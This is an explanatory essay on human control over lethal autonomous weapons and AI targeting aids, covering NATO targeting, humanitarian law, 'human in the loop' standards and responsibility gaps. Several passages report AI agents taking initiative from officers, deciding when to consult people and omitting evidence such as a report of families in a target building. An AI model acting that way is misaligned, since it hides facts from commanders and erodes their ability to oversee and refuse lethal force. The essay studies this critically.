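# Human control over lethal autonomous weapons, and review panels in decisions to use force

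## How a strike is decided and where machines enter

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The debate about human control over such weapons concerns which decisions to use force must stay with people, who those people should be, and what they need to know when they decide. Part of the answer is a cross-domain review panel, a group of lawyers, commanders, intelligence officers, engineers and others that a military may consult before it adopts a weapon or strikes a difficult target.

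Similar questions arise about decision-support systems, which don't fire weapons themselves. They find, rank or recommend targets or courses of action, and people then decide. The United States military relies heavily on one called the Maven Smart System. It grew out of an experiment that the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). A Pentagon official put its users at more than 100,000, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) recounts reports that US forces also used Maven to identify priority targets and help select munitions in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

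### From the commander's aim to the assessment

Militaries use "targeting" to mean choosing targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, divides the process into six phases. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Dorsey (2025) describes nearly the same six and notes that staff do not always move through them in order. To show who does what, this section uses an invented case in which an enemy force is firing rockets at a town and a NATO commander wants to stop it.

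The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, first approves the broad sets of targets that the force may attack. Within those sets, the commander states a measurable aim, in this case a sharp fall in rocket fire within a week, and the limits within which staff must pursue it. Staff also draw up a no-strike list of places and people that law or policy protects.

Intelligence analysts then study the rocket force as a system of launchers, crews, trucks and ammunition, and look for the part whose loss would hurt the enemy most. One analyst notices that the trucks keep returning to a warehouse on the edge of a second town. The team records in a file what the building is, where it stands, what it does and why it matters. Intelligence staff at least one command level higher coordinate a check of the file's accuracy.

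The warehouse now needs target validation, the check that a proposed target is lawful, correctly identified and worth attacking. Operations officers lead this step. Intelligence officers are responsible for the sources, a legal adviser checks the target against the law and the force's rules of engagement (its orders on when it may use force), and the commander or a delegate decides whether to validate it. Validation adds the target to a list from which the commander can later choose, but does not authorize an attack.

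A weapons specialist then works out which munition would destroy the stored rockets. A certified analyst uses a set method to prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the civilian harm the strike would cause. If the forecast is high, the two can consider a smaller weapon, another method of attack or a different hour, and run the estimate again.

The results go to the commander, who can place the warehouse on a prioritised list. The list is a formal order to the commander's land, sea or air forces to attack the targets on it. The target engagement authority, who is either the commander or a subordinate empowered to approve that kind of strike, decides whether to approve the strike itself. The commander remains responsible throughout, with advice from the legal adviser. NATO likewise treats the collateral damage estimate as something "to aid and not replace the judgement of the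 commander", and requires staff to keep formal records of the decision and the advice behind it.

The decision then passes to the air unit assigned to carry out the strike. Its members find the warehouse, fix its exact coordinates, track activity around it, including civilians' daily movements, and confirm that every restriction still holds before the operator releases the weapon. If families have taken shelter in the building overnight and the expected harm has become excessive, the crew must suspend the attack, even though everyone before them approved it.

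After a strike, intelligence staff estimate the damage, and operations staff judge whether the munition worked as expected. They track civilian casualties and advise the commander whether to strike again. Destroying a warehouse does not make the strike a success if the rocket fire continues. In that case the analysts chose the wrong part of the system, and they use that knowledge when the cycle begins again.

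Many attacks do not go through this full process. The NATO procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, and when a target appears unexpectedly, staff must fit the checks into the current period of operations, typically 24 hours. In a small unit, a few people may fill all the roles. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes typical Ukrainian and Russian drone missions, in which three to six people use one small drone to hit one target. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

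### Three legal duties

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, imposes three duties that recur at almost every step.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, so the ammunition warehouse is a lawful target but the grain store beside it is not. Objects with both military and civilian uses, such as a power station that supplies a barracks and a hospital, need closer analysis. When in doubt about whether a normally civilian object contributes to military action, NATO presumes that it does not.

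Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that codifies the rule, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If the warehouse held only a dozen old rockets and the blast would probably bring down an occupied apartment block, the commander would have to refuse the strike.

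The third duty, precautions in attack, requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. For example, if a market next to the warehouse is busy from eight in the morning until dusk, the attacker has a reason to strike at night.

These duties bind people and states, not programs. NATO places responsibility "at all levels, including governmental level", and Dorsey treats humans as ultimately responsible for compliance, whatever tools they use. If a program labels the grain store as an ammunition depot, the legal question is still what the commander and the crew knew and what they could reasonably have found out.

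Calculation alone cannot fulfil the duties either. A model can forecast that a strike will probably kill between two and five civilians, but whether that is excessive depends on the military value of destroying these rockets this week, and the two have no common unit. Dorsey's central worry about decision-support systems is that they encourage commanders to treat the forecast as settling whether the deaths would be excessive. The worry is credible because the forecast is a number, while the military advantage is usually a matter of someone's judgement.

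### Two meanings of "cross-domain"

A review panel is cross-domain mainly in the sense that its members come from different professions, as the people in the warehouse case do. NATO calls targeting a multidisciplinary process. Its targeting staff includes at least intelligence, operations and legal representatives, and commanders can add engineers, political advisers, specialists in local culture and others. Each can catch something that the rest would probably miss. A lawyer may not know that a certain fuse scatters fragments widely, and a weapons specialist may not know that the old library across the road has special legal protection.

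Soldiers more often use "domain" for an arena of war. NATO recognises five: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A cross-domain action starts in one arena and takes effect in another, as when a battery on land fires at a ship. In an example from CSIS, an Army surveillance drone cues a Navy munition that is closer to the target. Planners increasingly expect such combinations, and Edition D of *AJP-3*, NATO's doctrine for the conduct of operations, added multi-domain operations to its contents.

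The second sense matters for review when effects cross arenas. If the commander orders a cyber operation to cut the warehouse's power instead of bombing it, the attack may spread through connected systems to a water plant that no analyst had mapped. NATO's targeting doctrine states that methods for estimating collateral damage from cyber operations are still at an early stage, and it calls for advice from cyber staff who understand the particular capability. Reviewing a strike that crosses arenas therefore usually requires a wider range of expertise.

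### Where software enters

Militaries can use decision-support systems in nearly every phase. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide these systems' tasks into three kinds: describing (for example, flagging relevant images), predicting (where enemy troops will move) and recommending (which target to attack, and how).

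In their view, machine help with a commander's overall aims is probably still more aspiration than practice, although wargaming software may influence those aims indirectly. In target development, by contrast, systems already in use reportedly nominate and rank targets, for instance by comparing a person's pattern of movement with those of known suspects. In the invented case, a program might flag the warehouse because its truck traffic resembles that of depots found earlier. Other tools could suggest a munition or map nearby infrastructure for the collateral damage estimate.

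During the attack, software can track a target's location. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. After the attack, software can help assess the damage.

One platform may cover several of these steps. Maven combines satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, turns an observed threat into a task, weighs the available weapons and presents a commander with options. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven has more than 179 data feeds. The platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and about 5,000 afterwards.

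An autonomous weapon has a narrower role, in the execution phase, where it identifies, selects and attacks targets. Suppose that, instead of striking the warehouse, the commander sends a munition to circle over a valley for an hour and attack any rocket launcher its sensors recognise. People still set the target profile, the area and the duration. But they decided about launchers in general, and the weapon applies that decision to a particular vehicle that perhaps no one has seen. Some of the targeting therefore happens much earlier, when engineers define what counts as a launcher. An autonomous weapon need not contain artificial intelligence, and some definitions include landmines.

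### How a recommendation can shape a killing

If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a launcher, it attacks the bus unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect. Many people infer that decision support is safer because a human checks the output before anyone is harmed, and Dorsey argues that this inference has led them to underestimate its risks.

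One reason is that the software influences what people look at. An analyst who receives a ranked list of fifty buildings studies those fifty, or perhaps only the top ten, and may never see evidence that a building is harmless. A ranking that the operator cannot inspect may have selected the building several steps before the operator releases a weapon. Human Rights Watch makes a related point about law, that the decision-maker applies the rules to a representation of the situation and may be unable to test whether that representation is accurate.

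Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Israel reportedly used a system called Lavender in Gaza to nominate tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. Journalists at *+972 Magazine* reported that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each nomination before a strike, in many cases only to confirm that the target was male, although they knew that the system was wrong in a certain proportion of cases. One officer described himself as a rubber stamp. The figures come from investigative reporting, not a published military record, so they deserve some caution. Manson describes a milder case, a US Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. The two accounts do not show how common the habit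 is, but they show that a person can formally make every decision while mostly accepting the software's choices.

A system's category can also depend on its settings. The American Patriot air-defence missile system is close to decision support in manual mode, in which it detects and selects a target and an operator decides whether to engage. In "auto-fire" mode it engages by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

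The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomous weapons and defines them by their ability to "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". CSIS argues that this definition isn't limited to drones and missiles, so command software that assigns targets and launches other weapons without an operator should count as well. That follows from the wording. But CSIS also proposes covering any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, this would include programs that only make recommendations, and would obscure whether a person still decides. The terms remain unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap, states dispute the wording in Geneva, and a presidential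 memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

The Pentagon maintains that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its software does not select or strike targets autonomously. Bloomberg reporters reviewed an unpublished targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. According to their account, relayed in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes humans as initiating actions today but envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under such a system, the commander in the warehouse case would be watching a strike that software had begun, and would have to notice a reason to stop it.

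## What "human in the loop" requires

The loop is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A commander who watches a strike that software has begun is "on the loop", not "in" it. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase "human in the loop" as early as 1965, in a review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

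People who write about weapons now distinguish three positions. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself without supervision.

### One weapon, three positions

An automatic sentry gun at the edge of a base might have two settings. In the first, it detects a moving figure and waits for a guard to press a button before firing. In the second, it fires after ten seconds unless the guard cancels. If the guard chooses the second setting and then leaves the post, the gun goes from needing a person's approval to firing with no one supervising it, even though its camera, barrel and software are the same.

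Real weapons have such settings too. The Patriot, for example, has manual and "auto-fire" modes. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives into a target. Its manufacturer, STM, advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes", according to Bode's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025). A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 to attack without human supervision. STM disagreed and said that an operator fully performs its missions. Inspecting the aircraft could not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on how the forces used it at the time. Bode finds that most loitering munitions appear to have a latent ability to attack without a person's approval.

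Losing a radio link can have the same effect as changing a setting. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian developer's June 2026 account of ten drones that lost contact with their operators, then found and attacked targets by themselves.

Experts disagree about the labels even when nobody changes the settings. Bode places the operator of the French Crotale air-defence system on the loop, with a brief chance to override the software's choice. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun as out of the loop because no one can monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine, even though a person may be able to intervene.

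The label also depends on what the loop includes. In DiNapoli's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving as a whole, but on the loop if it is only the control of speed and distance. The US Air Force plans uncrewed aircraft that will follow a fighter pilot's general instructions, which one official compared to calling plays in football. It is unclear whether such a pilot would be in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of it. A promise to keep a human in the loop is therefore of little use unless the speaker specifies which decision the human will make.

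### What American policy requires

American officials have often treated "human in the loop" as a guarantee. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". By 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said of having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible anymore." DiNapoli quotes both men. The Pentagon still maintains that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

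Directive 3000.09 contains no such guarantee. The word "loop" does not occur in the 2023 text. The directive instead tells the Department of Defense to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It then sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. (*Warfare* calls supervised weapons semi-autonomous, which contradicts the directive and is a common source of confusion.)

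Under the directive, an operator may select one tank or a particular formation of tanks as a target. A model of tank is too general, so a munition sent to destroy any tank of that model is autonomous. A "fire and forget" missile can be semi-autonomous even though it steers itself after launch, as long as the operator chose its target.

The directive allows the department to adopt autonomous weapons and sets out how. Top officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use, but they approve the weapon, not each attack. Some supervised weapons, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles, don't need this approval. The directive therefore cannot require a person to approve every attack.

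The officials' statements can still be true in a weaker sense. The officials may be describing the current rules of engagement, which a later order can change, or counting the decision to launch as part of the loop. American policy has used the phrase as an actual limit for nuclear weapons. A 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

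### Three rival standards

Requiring a person to approve each attack is the easiest standard to state and to check. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide to start every attack shortly before it happens. But this standard sets no minimum for the quality of the decision, so an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on satisfies it. DiNapoli adds that it directs attention away from earlier human work, such as design and testing, and tempts policymakers to put a person somewhere in the process and consider the problem solved.

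The American standard, "appropriate human judgment", can cover that earlier work. Under the directive, trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must stop or request further input. What is appropriate can vary, so a gun that shoots down missiles at sea may need less supervision than a drone over a city. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

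In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require weapons to have a means of intervention or termination, and the military to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgment, whereas the directive's central rule is that the design must allow them to. Even so, the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons, and its draft would not require human approval of each attack.

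Meaningful human control is the demand that a person's part in an attack be informed, timely and effective, and not a formality. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and find that it still has no universally accepted definition. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous, although "appropriate" is hardly more precise. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw four common elements from earlier definitions:

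- operators with enough training and information to make informed decisions
- a means to intervene, and enough time to use it
- a weapon that testing has shown to be predictable and reliable
- a system of accountability that runs from design to retirement

The same attack can meet one standard and fail the other. An operator who has three seconds to approve a strike on a house satisfies the demand for approval of each attack, but it is hard to call that meaningful control. A commander who has studied an empty valley all morning might send a munition there to destroy any rocket launcher it finds within ten minutes. Nobody approves the individual attack, yet the commander may control the result much better than the operator. Diplomats in Geneva have since moved to a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is compatible with both views.

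### Responding to reasons and tracing to a person

The most developed attempt to define meaningful control comes from philosophy. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A heavily drugged person may not respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person responds to reasons that are not really theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its controls and the people around it as one decision process, which must meet the same two conditions.

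Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander will not attack a building with children inside. The system would have to detect any children and hold back, and it would also have to register when none were present. It must be able to do both across the situations the weapon could plausibly meet, not only in the one that arises.

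A good score in testing does not satisfy the tracking condition if the score depends on a coincidence. A well-known image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies, but it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon whose software had learned to recognise rocket launchers by the dirt tracks that lead to them could mistake a farm at the end of a track for a launcher.

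The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be present during the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver who can no longer control the car is still responsible for a crash, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

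The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that role, but they overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. The two groups have both kinds of understanding between them, but no one person has both, so no one satisfies the condition. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) describes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

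Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for control, because that person may lack information or may influence only the less important parts of the process. Nor, in their view, does control strictly require a person to approve each attack. On this point they partly agree with Roorda, who had argued earlier that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep control of a weapon that attacks without an operator. But they object that a procedure can assign a task to someone who is unable to do it. The commander would have to judge how well the weapon distinguishes civilians in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off in time. In 2018 they doubted that commanders could do all this. They also doubted that the robots of the day could respond to legal requirements on a changing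 battlefield, but left open that later ones might.

The account has limits, some of which it acknowledges. Control does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon and is plainly culpable. People can also disagree about whose reasons count, and someone must still decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. The two conditions give a reviewer good questions to ask about a weapon, but they don't set a threshold for approving it.

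### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would replace "control" with "command". They argue that close control cancels the speed and flexibility that make autonomous machines useful, and that it fails when an enemy jams the communications link. They would instead treat the machine as a subordinate under mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve the aim.

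The main example is a robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through at first, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves once the message arrives.

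Approval after the event seems sensible for an evacuation but not for an attack, because it cannot bring anyone back. If a machine may relax its limits whenever it loses contact, those limits do not protect the people it might kill. Human command could work as a standard for the use of force only if some limits were absolute. The criticism of control applies strongly to requiring approval of each attack, but less to the tracking and tracing conditions, which already allow a commander to set the terms in advance.

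DiNapoli has similar worries but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He would drop the language of loops and make meaningful human control the Pentagon's standard for AI in targeting. He thinks the department already applies such a standard, though in a disjointed form.

### When software takes the initiative

Both proposals assume that people still form the intention and understand the situation. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that some AI agents undermine that assumption. These agents use a large language model to plan steps, operate other software, check the results and try again. Militaries could use them to combine drone footage, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture of the battlefield.

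Older software asks for human input at points its developers fixed in advance. With an agent, the language model largely determines when to ask. If an image is unclear, the agent may send another drone to look instead of consulting an analyst. This is what Davidovic means by moving initiative away from people. Interpretation also moves from people to the agent, which turns an order to maintain air superiority over a sector into a list of smaller goals and can rearrange them as events unfold. The agent's stored record of earlier missions can also change how it treats new evidence, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the officer in charge.

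Davidovic argues that human judgement must at least form part of the explanation of why a target was struck, and that a signature on evidence chosen by an agent does not meet this minimum, even though an officer still decides whether to strike. In Davidovic's comparison, a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene of a murder and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charges. Anyone asking why an innocent person was in court would look first at what the police officer left out, and only then at the signature.

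Davidovic's comparison is persuasive, but it proves less than she wants. Human analysts also decide what a commander sees, and nobody thinks this makes the commander's judgement meaningless. The difference is that a commander can question an analyst, who has to answer for what he left out. Staff might recover some of that accountability by checking an agent's records against the original evidence. Davidovic doubts that people could do this in real time, given the volume of data, and expects they would need further AI tools to help. She may be right about a fast-moving battle, but her case is weaker for a plan that staff have a day to examine.

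She also acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have taken such uses. But she quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for developing agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### Five tests of a real decision

The rival accounts use different words, but together they suggest five tests of whether a person has really made a decision. This is a working list, not an official standard.

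The person needs enough information, including the facts that make the attack lawful or unlawful and any important evidence the software discarded. The person also needs enough time to take in those facts and question them. Competence means training in the law and in how this particular weapon goes wrong. Authority to refuse means the person can say no without first getting permission or expecting punishment. Finally, a refusal has to take effect. Liu and Xu give the example of a diagnostic tool that overrides a doctor's correction, which they regard as a fundamental failure of control.

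A decision has to pass all five tests. Even a well-trained officer with an hour to think has no control if the missile will launch whatever they decide. It is equally important to apply the tests to the decision that determines who or what the weapon will hit. Sometimes a person makes that decision long before the attack.

### Four cases

With a warship's automatic gun, the captain's decision to switch it to automatic matters more than the operator's supervision. Navies adopted such guns because low-flying missiles left crews too little time to react. Bode notes that air-defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide, so an operator who watches the gun fails the time test for any single missile. The captain decides earlier, can study the air traffic, knows the weapon, and can leave it off or turn it off again. In open sea, where almost nothing except a missile flies low and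 fast towards the ship, the captain's decision can pass all five tests.

It stops passing when the surroundings change. If the ship sails under a busy air route, for example, the captain's information is out of date and the decision must be made again. Bode identifies problems in how people and machines work together as a factor in several air-defence disasters, including the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Operators who have little to do for hours may not understand the situation when they suddenly have to act.

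The second case is an operator who approves a strike on a person from a computer-generated list. This operator is in the loop in the strictest sense, since no attack happens without approval. But if the accounts of Israel's Lavender system are accurate, officers spent 20 seconds on each name, which was not enough to find out why the software had listed a man, or whether he still belonged to an armed group, if he ever did. They knew that some names were wrong but could not tell which. They lacked the information and time to decide well, even without automation bias. A person in the loop can therefore have less control than a captain who approves no individual shot.

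The commander who sends a loitering munition over a valley to attack any rocket launcher falls between these cases. The munition counts as autonomous under the directive because "any launcher" is a type of target. The commander makes the real decision, on the area, duration and target type, before launch, and may have plenty of time to make it. But the commander's information gets older while the munition flies. The anti-personnel models that Bode examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A tenfold increase in range means a hundredfold increase in the area a munition can reach, from about 79 square kilometres to about 7,850.

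Approving a munition to search for ten minutes over a valley that scouts have just checked is a very different decision from approving six hours over a district full of farms and roads. The commander must also be competent to make that decision, which requires knowing which civilian vehicles the sensors might mistake for a launcher. A refusal before launch is certain to take effect. After launch, it takes effect only if the communications link works and someone is watching, or if the munition aborts automatically when conditions change.

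In the last case, an officer has an afternoon to review a strike plan drafted by an AI agent. The officer knows the law, may reject the plan and is under no unusual pressure. This looks like the best decision of the four, but if the agent left out a report that families had moved into the target building, the officer could study the plan all afternoon and never learn of it. To pass the test of information, the officer needs access to the original evidence and a record of what the agent discarded, preferably with help from an analyst who has not worked from the agent's summary. The officer also needs to know what the agent has already started, because drones it sent ahead may keep following the target after the plan is rejected unless someone recalls them.

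## The argument that a person must answer for each use of force

All five tests of a real decision assume that a person should decide. A common reason for this is that someone must be able to answer for each killing in war. Answering for an act here means owing others an explanation of it and deserving any blame that follows.

The best-known example, from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), is an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but in this case no human chose to bomb the soldiers.

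In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can rightly answer for it.
2. A machine cannot answer for a killing.
3. If a machine makes the decisive choice, no person is fully responsible for the killing.
4. Therefore, a person must make the decisive choice.

The argument has a weak point even if its premises are true. It starts from the requirement that someone answer for the killing, but it shows at most that nobody answers for it *fully*. A commander who is partly responsible might meet that requirement.

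### Whether every killing needs someone to answer for it

Sparrow's main reason is respect. He argues that an army that kills without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. His practical reason is that rules such as distinction govern people's conduct, so nobody can enforce them without knowing whose conduct was at issue. If courts could never identify that person, prosecutions would stop and armies would have less reason to obey the rules.

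Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, so he does not require that someone be to blame for every death. His condition rules out a weapon only if its nature makes it typically impossible to identify who is responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, because the people who lay them do not decide who will die.

Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. They compare weapons with bridges. If an engineer builds a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being at fault. The extra money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere. For some products, only long-run figures show whether they meet the standard, so one patient's hallucination does not prove that a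 malaria drug is too dangerous. The company that sells the drug is still responsible for a side effect it knew about, even if it does not deserve blame.

The comparison with bridges is weaker on fairness. Drivers mostly benefit from a bridge, whereas a family living beside a battlefield never agreed to a weapon's error rate and may gain nothing from the weapon. Simpson and Müller recognise that risks can fall on people who do not benefit, and they give governments the duty to regulate. On their account, someone must still answer for exposing people to the risk, though perhaps nobody deserves blame for a particular death.

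### Why a machine cannot answer

Sparrow argues that damaging or destroying a robot would not punish it unless the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally. A robot that could suffer like that would have moral claims, and its destruction should trouble us as much as a soldier's death. Armies would then lose their main reason for sending robots to war. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, the legal scholar Spadaro (2023) adds that a machine cannot form the state of mind that a crime requires, and that the threat of punishment cannot deter it.

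Few people in this debate dispute that a person must answer for each use of force, but one theory of responsibility could make this less certain. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon distinguish the view that people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control over what they do, from the view that responsibility comes from our practices of praising and blaming each other. If the second view is right, machines might become responsible once enough people blamed them.

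Some evidence suggests that people could come to blame autonomous weapons themselves. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. But attributing agency is not the same as assigning blame, and even widespread blame would not make the weapon responsible, just as it would not make small children responsible. The study is better evidence that soldiers might excuse themselves by blaming the machine than that the machine would deserve the blame.

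### Whether the machine's choice removes a person's responsibility

Matthias (2004) introduced the idea of a responsibility gap outside the debate about weapons, in *The responsibility gap*. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. A manufacturer normally transfers control of a machine to its operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. The operator then answers for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer answers for them if it does not.

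A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement. Matthias describes a Mars rover that records which kinds of ground were easy to cross and plans its route accordingly. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator never directed it there, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm that relied on experience the rover gained on Mars. Nobody had enough control over the rover's action to answer for it, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

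Sparrow applies similar reasoning to weapons. Programmers may have warned the buyer about a weapon's limits, and they cannot predict everything it will learn. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. Commanders are a harder case, because those who order artillery fire accept that some shells will land off target, and answer for them. Sparrow agrees that existing weapons are like artillery, but he argues that a weapon that really chose its own targets would be more like a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too immature to answer for a killing.

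Simpson and Müller accept the comparison with child soldiers but draw the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, much like letting a learner drive alone. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes the related point that the commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost all cases some person is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy.

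These replies are convincing when a commander releases a weapon that nobody understands, but less convincing when the commander studied the test results, had scouts check the valley and set tight limits, and the weapon still bombed surrendering soldiers. Knowing that a weapon might go wrong somehow is different from being able to foresee this attack. If knowing of a general risk were enough for blame, a general who knows that every large army contains a few criminals would be to blame for all their crimes.

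Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, distinguishes hard cases, in which no human acted intentionally or carelessly, from easy cases, in which someone used the weapon as a tool for a crime, for example by programming it to target civilians. Any responsibility gap is therefore limited to the hard cases.

How often hard cases arise depends on the weapon. A munition that compares shapes with a stored pattern is fairly similar to artillery. An AI agent like the one Davidovic describes, which sets its own smaller goals and learns from earlier missions, is more like Sparrow's aircraft. In *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Leveringhaus also regards autonomous weapons as currently problematic because they are unpredictable, although he finds some of the other moral arguments against them unconvincing.

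In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that commanders must not use a weapon in a setting where they cannot reliably understand how it will behave, and that they are culpable if they do. This rule would close much of the gap, because releasing an unpredictable weapon would itself be a wrong, and the commander would answer for it. The rule would not cover the rare failure of a weapon that people had good reason to trust.

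### What commanders and states answer for in law

"Command responsibility" has a broad meaning and a narrow one. Filler uses the broad meaning when he describes a US Navy captain who was asleep in her cabin when her ship had a negligent collision. The navy relieves her of command anyway, because she is responsible for the ship and for how its crew works. Losing a command is a serious penalty but not a criminal conviction.

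The narrow meaning is a doctrine of criminal law, which Spadaro also calls superior responsibility. It makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish, and it has three basic elements:

- a relationship between a superior and a subordinate, in which the superior has effective control
- the superior's knowledge of the subordinate's crime, or in some versions a failure to know what the superior should have known
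- the superior's failure to take necessary and reasonable measures

Some lawyers would apply the doctrine of command responsibility by treating an autonomous weapon as the commander's subordinate. Spadaro rejects this because the doctrine concerns relationships between people and requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. On this view, if a munition unexpectedly hits a bus, prosecutors would have to show that the commander or operator personally committed a crime. For most war crimes, that means proving intent or knowledge, so a careless mistake may not be enough. The doctrine still applies to human subordinates, so a commander who learns that crews are releasing munitions over villages must stop them.

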